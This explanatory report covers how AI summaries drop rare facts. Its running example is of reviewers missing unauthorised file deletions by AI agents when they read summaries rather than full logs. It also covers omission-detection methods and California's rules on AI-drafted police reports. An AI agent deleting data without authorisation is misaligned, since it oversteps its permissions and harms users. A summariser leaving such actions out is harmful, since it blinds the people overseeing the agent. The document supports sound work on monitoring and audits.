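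Some verdicts would change even without a summary, because a model can give different answers to the same text. The financial study measured this by having each model decide three times. If a reviewer's verdict changes in 8% of cases when it reads the same record twice, and in 20% when it reads the summary instead of the record, the summary accounts for roughly 12 of those 20 percentage points.

A loss can be serious even when few verdicts change, just as it can be when the completeness score is high. In the running example, a careful reviewer would change the verdict in only 0.3% of all sessions, but in 30% of those with an unauthorised deletion. The test also misses any deletion that the reviewer overlooks in the full log, because the two verdicts then match even though both are wrong.

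Estimating mutual information, as He and colleagues did, needs no planted details, questions or verdicts, but it is too coarse to detect the loss of a rare fact. Telling 10,000 logs apart takes log₂(10,000), or 13.3 bits, and the answer to the question about deletions accounts for only 0.081 of those bits. A summariser could leave out everything about deletions and still score more than 99% of the maximum.

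### How many cases a test needs

To rule out an omission rate above 1% with 95% confidence, a company needs to check 299 relevant details and find none left out. If a summariser omits a share q of relevant details, the chance that it keeps all n details in a sample is (1 − q)ⁿ, and 0.99ⁿ first falls below 0.05 when n is 299.

A session is relevant only if it contains the kind of detail in question. If one session in 1,000 does, a random sample needs about 299,000 sessions to include 299 relevant ones, and someone has to go through the originals to find them. At $20 a log, the price assumed earlier for a human check, that would cost about $6 million. If the company plants the detail itself, it needs only 299 sessions and already knows what is in them.

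Even a good summariser will often fail this test. One that leaves out 0.5% of the details meets the 1% requirement but has a 78% chance of omitting at least one of the 299. A company that wants to allow one omission needs 473 cases.

A looser target needs far fewer documents. *CARE* (Bedi, Lin and colleagues, 2026) applies the same formula to a system that looks for omissions in medical summaries. The target is 95% confidence that the system misses no more than 15% of the omissions in a document on average. This requires at least 19 documents, because 0.85¹⁹ is just under 0.05.

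These numbers hold only if the cases are independent. Planting the same deletion in 299 nearly identical logs is closer to one test than to 299. Similarly, the 750 tests by Wang and colleagues give a lot of evidence about their 15 rules but much less about rules in general.

### How to spend 500 readings

Suppose the company with the 10,000 sessions has time to read 500 of the original logs. The reviewer opens the 70 whose summaries mention an unauthorised deletion, and 430 of the others at random. On average, those 430 contain about 1.3 of the 30 deletions that the summaries omitted. If a better summariser raised the retention rate from 70% to 90%, the reviewer would find 20 more deletions from the summaries.

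The table compares this improvement with some other changes, using the same 500 readings. It rests on these assumptions:

- Links from each claim to the log let the reviewer check a mentioned deletion in a tenth of the usual time, which leaves time for 63 more logs.
- If software copies every deletion command into the summaries, 900 clean sessions also show one, because their users had asked for a deletion. The reviewer chooses at random among the sessions with an unexplained command.
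- A second model that reads every log just to look for unauthorised deletions finds 24 of the 30 hidden ones, and wrongly flags 1% of the clean sessions.

| Change to the pipeline | Deletions found, on average |
|---|---|
| None | 71.3 |
| Links from claims to the log | 71.5 |
| Copied deletion commands | 83.9 |
| Summaries that mention 90 deletions | 90.4 |
| A second model that looks for deletions | 94.2 |

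Other assumptions would change the order, but random reading would remain a poor way to find rare cases. It is more useful for measuring the loss, though one audit is not enough. About a quarter of audits of this size would find none of the hidden deletions, so finding none would not rule out that there were 67. Twelve monthly audits would find about 16 if the loss stayed the same, which is enough for a rough estimate. Random audits are also worth doing because they can turn up problems that nobody had thought of planting.

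### Copying, linking and querying

Copying a field word for word into the summary is often the easiest fix. An ordinary program can do it, and the detail no longer depends on the summariser's judgment. The separate list of rules that Wang and colleagues tested works on the same principle. For deletions, the program would have to copy the user's instructions as well as the commands. But each extra field makes the summary longer, and a reviewer can overlook a detail in a long summary just as in a long log. Someone also has to choose the fields in advance.

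Links from the summary to the source help a reader check what the summary contains. They are much less useful for finding omissions, because omitted material has no sentence in the summary to link from.

Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs (2026), in *COVERAGE-TRACE*, therefore start from the source. In one of their examples, the source reports that nearly three quarters of primary schools performed well. They change this to two thirds and leave the summary as it is. A language model then calculates how probable the summary is given each version of the source:

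Δ = average log p(summary | original) − average log p(summary | altered),

where the averages run over the tokens of the summary. If the summary mentions the three quarters, it fits the altered source less well, and Δ is large. If the summary leaves the figure out, Δ is close to zero.

A test of this method used 80 pairs of meeting summaries that differed in whether they included a particular fact. With several alterations per fact, the AUROC was between 0.76 and 0.83 for four models, where guessing gives 0.5. It fell to between 0.59 and 0.62 with a single alteration and the effect of merely rewording the source subtracted, which means that much of the signal came from the wording. A tester also has to name the fact first, so the method suits checking known details better than finding unknown ones.

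Letting the reviewer query the source removes the need to predict every question. But the reviewer has to think to ask, and the physicians who had both a summary and the record relied on the summary alone for most questions. A company can reduce this problem by running some queries automatically, such as a search of every log for deletion commands, whatever the summaries contain. It can then use the escalation rule described earlier to decide which results a person should check.

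### A second reader with a different brief

A second summariser with the same instructions may leave out the same facts, so it is likely to add more if its task is to find what the first one missed. Lin, Welch and colleagues (2026), in *OmitEHR*, built a system of this kind for summaries of hospital stays. They trained a small model on 3,500 past admissions to predict which sentences in a patient's notes a doctor would include in the summary. For a new patient, the system picks the 100 sentences with the highest scores. A language model then checks which of these the AI summary doesn't cover, and the system shows them to the doctor.

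Two doctors reviewed the new system's top ten suggestions for each of 25 summaries by Gemini 2.5 Pro. At least one doctor confirmed 56% of the suggestions as meaningful omissions, and both confirmed 28%. For another system, which used a language model to judge importance, the figures were 33% and 7%. The new system found at least one omission that both doctors confirmed in 24 of the 25 summaries.

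The check took less than 20 seconds and cost between $0.03 and $0.13 per summary, or $300 to $1,300 for 10,000 summaries. Checking summaries of agent logs could cost more. Agent logs also lack a large archive of expert summaries from which a model could learn what matters. A model trained on doctors' summaries may learn to ignore whatever doctors usually leave out.

These results measure only precision. To measure recall, the share of omissions the system caught, the doctors would have had to read the full notes, about 580 sentences per patient, and Lin and colleagues did not have the resources for that. Even with automatic checks, people still need to read some complete records.

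The system by Bedi and colleagues uses a language model to score each source sentence for importance and for how well the summary covers it. It then shows the doctor the sentences that seem both important and missing. In a small study, three clinicians working without the system noticed 50.4% of the omissions. When they used it, either they or the system identified 79.0%. The share the clinicians noticed themselves rose to 60.3%, but that change could be due to chance. The average review took about 11 minutes with or without the system. No clinician scored the edited summaries, so the study does not show that the summaries were better.

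Long records were much harder. To meet the 15% target on the three sets of longer documents, the system had to show the reviewer between 62% and 72% of the source sentences, which is not much less work than reading everything. The target is also an average, so the system could meet it and still miss at least one omission in 56% to 94% of the documents in those sets.

### Reasons not to keep everything

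All these ways of going back to the source require that someone has kept it, as do re-grounding a later stage and rewriting a summary from the full record. Deleting the originals can make an omission permanent, although keeping them is not enough to reveal what a summary left out.

Storage is a minor cost for text. Ten thousand logs of a million tokens each would take up about 40 gigabytes, which fits on a phone. Video needs much more space. A police force with 1,000 cameras that each record four hours a day would add about four terabytes daily, at one gigabyte an hour.

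Privacy is often the stronger reason not to keep full logs. An agent's log can contain passwords, medical details and private messages. Leaving these out of a summary protects people, but it can also deprive a reviewer of information they need. A large archive also attracts thieves, and its owner may later use it in ways that the people in it never agreed to.

A company can limit these risks by restricting access to the logs and setting a date to delete them. It could also keep only some of the logs for longer. Keeping a random 5% would help it measure the loss, but would preserve only 1.5 of the 30 hidden deletions on average. If it kept every log with a deletion command, it would keep 1,000 logs under the assumptions above, including all 100 with an unauthorised deletion. That would be much better for investigating deletions, but the company might not have the logs it needs to answer a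 new question about copied data.

### California's law on AI-written police reports

Police departments face these choices when they use AI to draft reports. The Los Angeles police have a $235 million deal with the company Axon that includes a tool for drafting summaries of encounters from body-camera audio, according to the Los Angeles Times' *San Diego looks at using AI to help officers write police reports* (2026). San Diego's police banned AI-written reports earlier in the year but began looking for a similar program in July.

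Axon's Draft One program drafts reports that police officers edit and sign, and that prosecutors and judges may then rely on. In 2025 the digital rights group EFF found that the program used only the camera's audio, not its video, and did not save its drafts. An Axon product manager had explained that the company did not want to create "more disclosure headaches" for its customers or leave extra copies in circulation. EFF objected that without the draft, nobody could tell which parts of the report the officer had written.

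California's governor approved SB 524 on 10 October 2025, according to GovBuddy's *SB 524* (2025). The law is now section 13663 of the California Penal Code. If an officer uses AI to write any part of an official report, the report must name the program, and the officer must sign to confirm the facts are correct. The police must keep the first draft for as long as they keep the report. They must also keep a record of who used the AI and which video or audio, if any, it worked from.

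A defence lawyer who obtains the first draft can compare it with the final report and see what the officer removed. But the law defines the first draft as the text the AI alone produced, and that text is already a summary. If the AI left out a witness's remark and the officer did not add it, the remark will be missing from both versions. The lawyer would need the recording to find it. Section 13663 requires the police to identify the recording but sets no period for keeping it, though other rules may.

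Axon's *Draft One User Guide* announced a setting, available from December 2025, that keeps original drafts. It is off by default so that agencies can update their policies first. The guide also warns agencies that keep reports longer than recordings not to use the option that deletes a draft along with its recording.

When an agency expunges a report in Axon's records system, the software also deletes the drafts, since they could reveal what the agency had to erase. If the agency seals only part of a report and redacts the narrative, the software deletes the whole draft. An agency that still needs the draft has to save a copy first.

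Keeping the original recording helps a later reviewer only if they can open it. Axon's default settings for a new user role let people read transcripts but not watch the recordings. This limits who can see sensitive footage, but an officer with only the transcript can't check for a gesture that nobody described aloud.

*AI is writing police reports, but studies find it doesn't save time* (Fradella and White, 2026) describes an Australian test in which an officer tried Draft One on an old case. The tool wrote that a man with a hidden firearm had threatened a woman's life, although she had said in the body-camera footage that there were no threats. The officer caught the error. This was a distortion rather than an omission, but the recording still mattered, because a first draft would only have repeated the error.

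In November 2026, an Arizona court commissioner, Daniel Fenzel, had to decide whether there were grounds to hold a suspected drunk driver. ABC15's *MCAO warns law enforcement about AI use in police narratives* reports that the officer had written the arrest report with an AI tool from Truleo. According to a note on the report, all the facts came from the officer's account, but the court had not received that account. Fenzel wrote that, without more information about the AI's part in the report, the court could not judge whether an AI had written some or all of the allegations. He did not find sufficient grounds and ordered the driver's release.

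California's rule on first drafts covers what the AI wrote, not what the officer told it, so it would not have solved this problem. If the officer's account was a recording, the police might have had to identify it, but if the officer typed it, section 13663 would not have required anyone to keep it.
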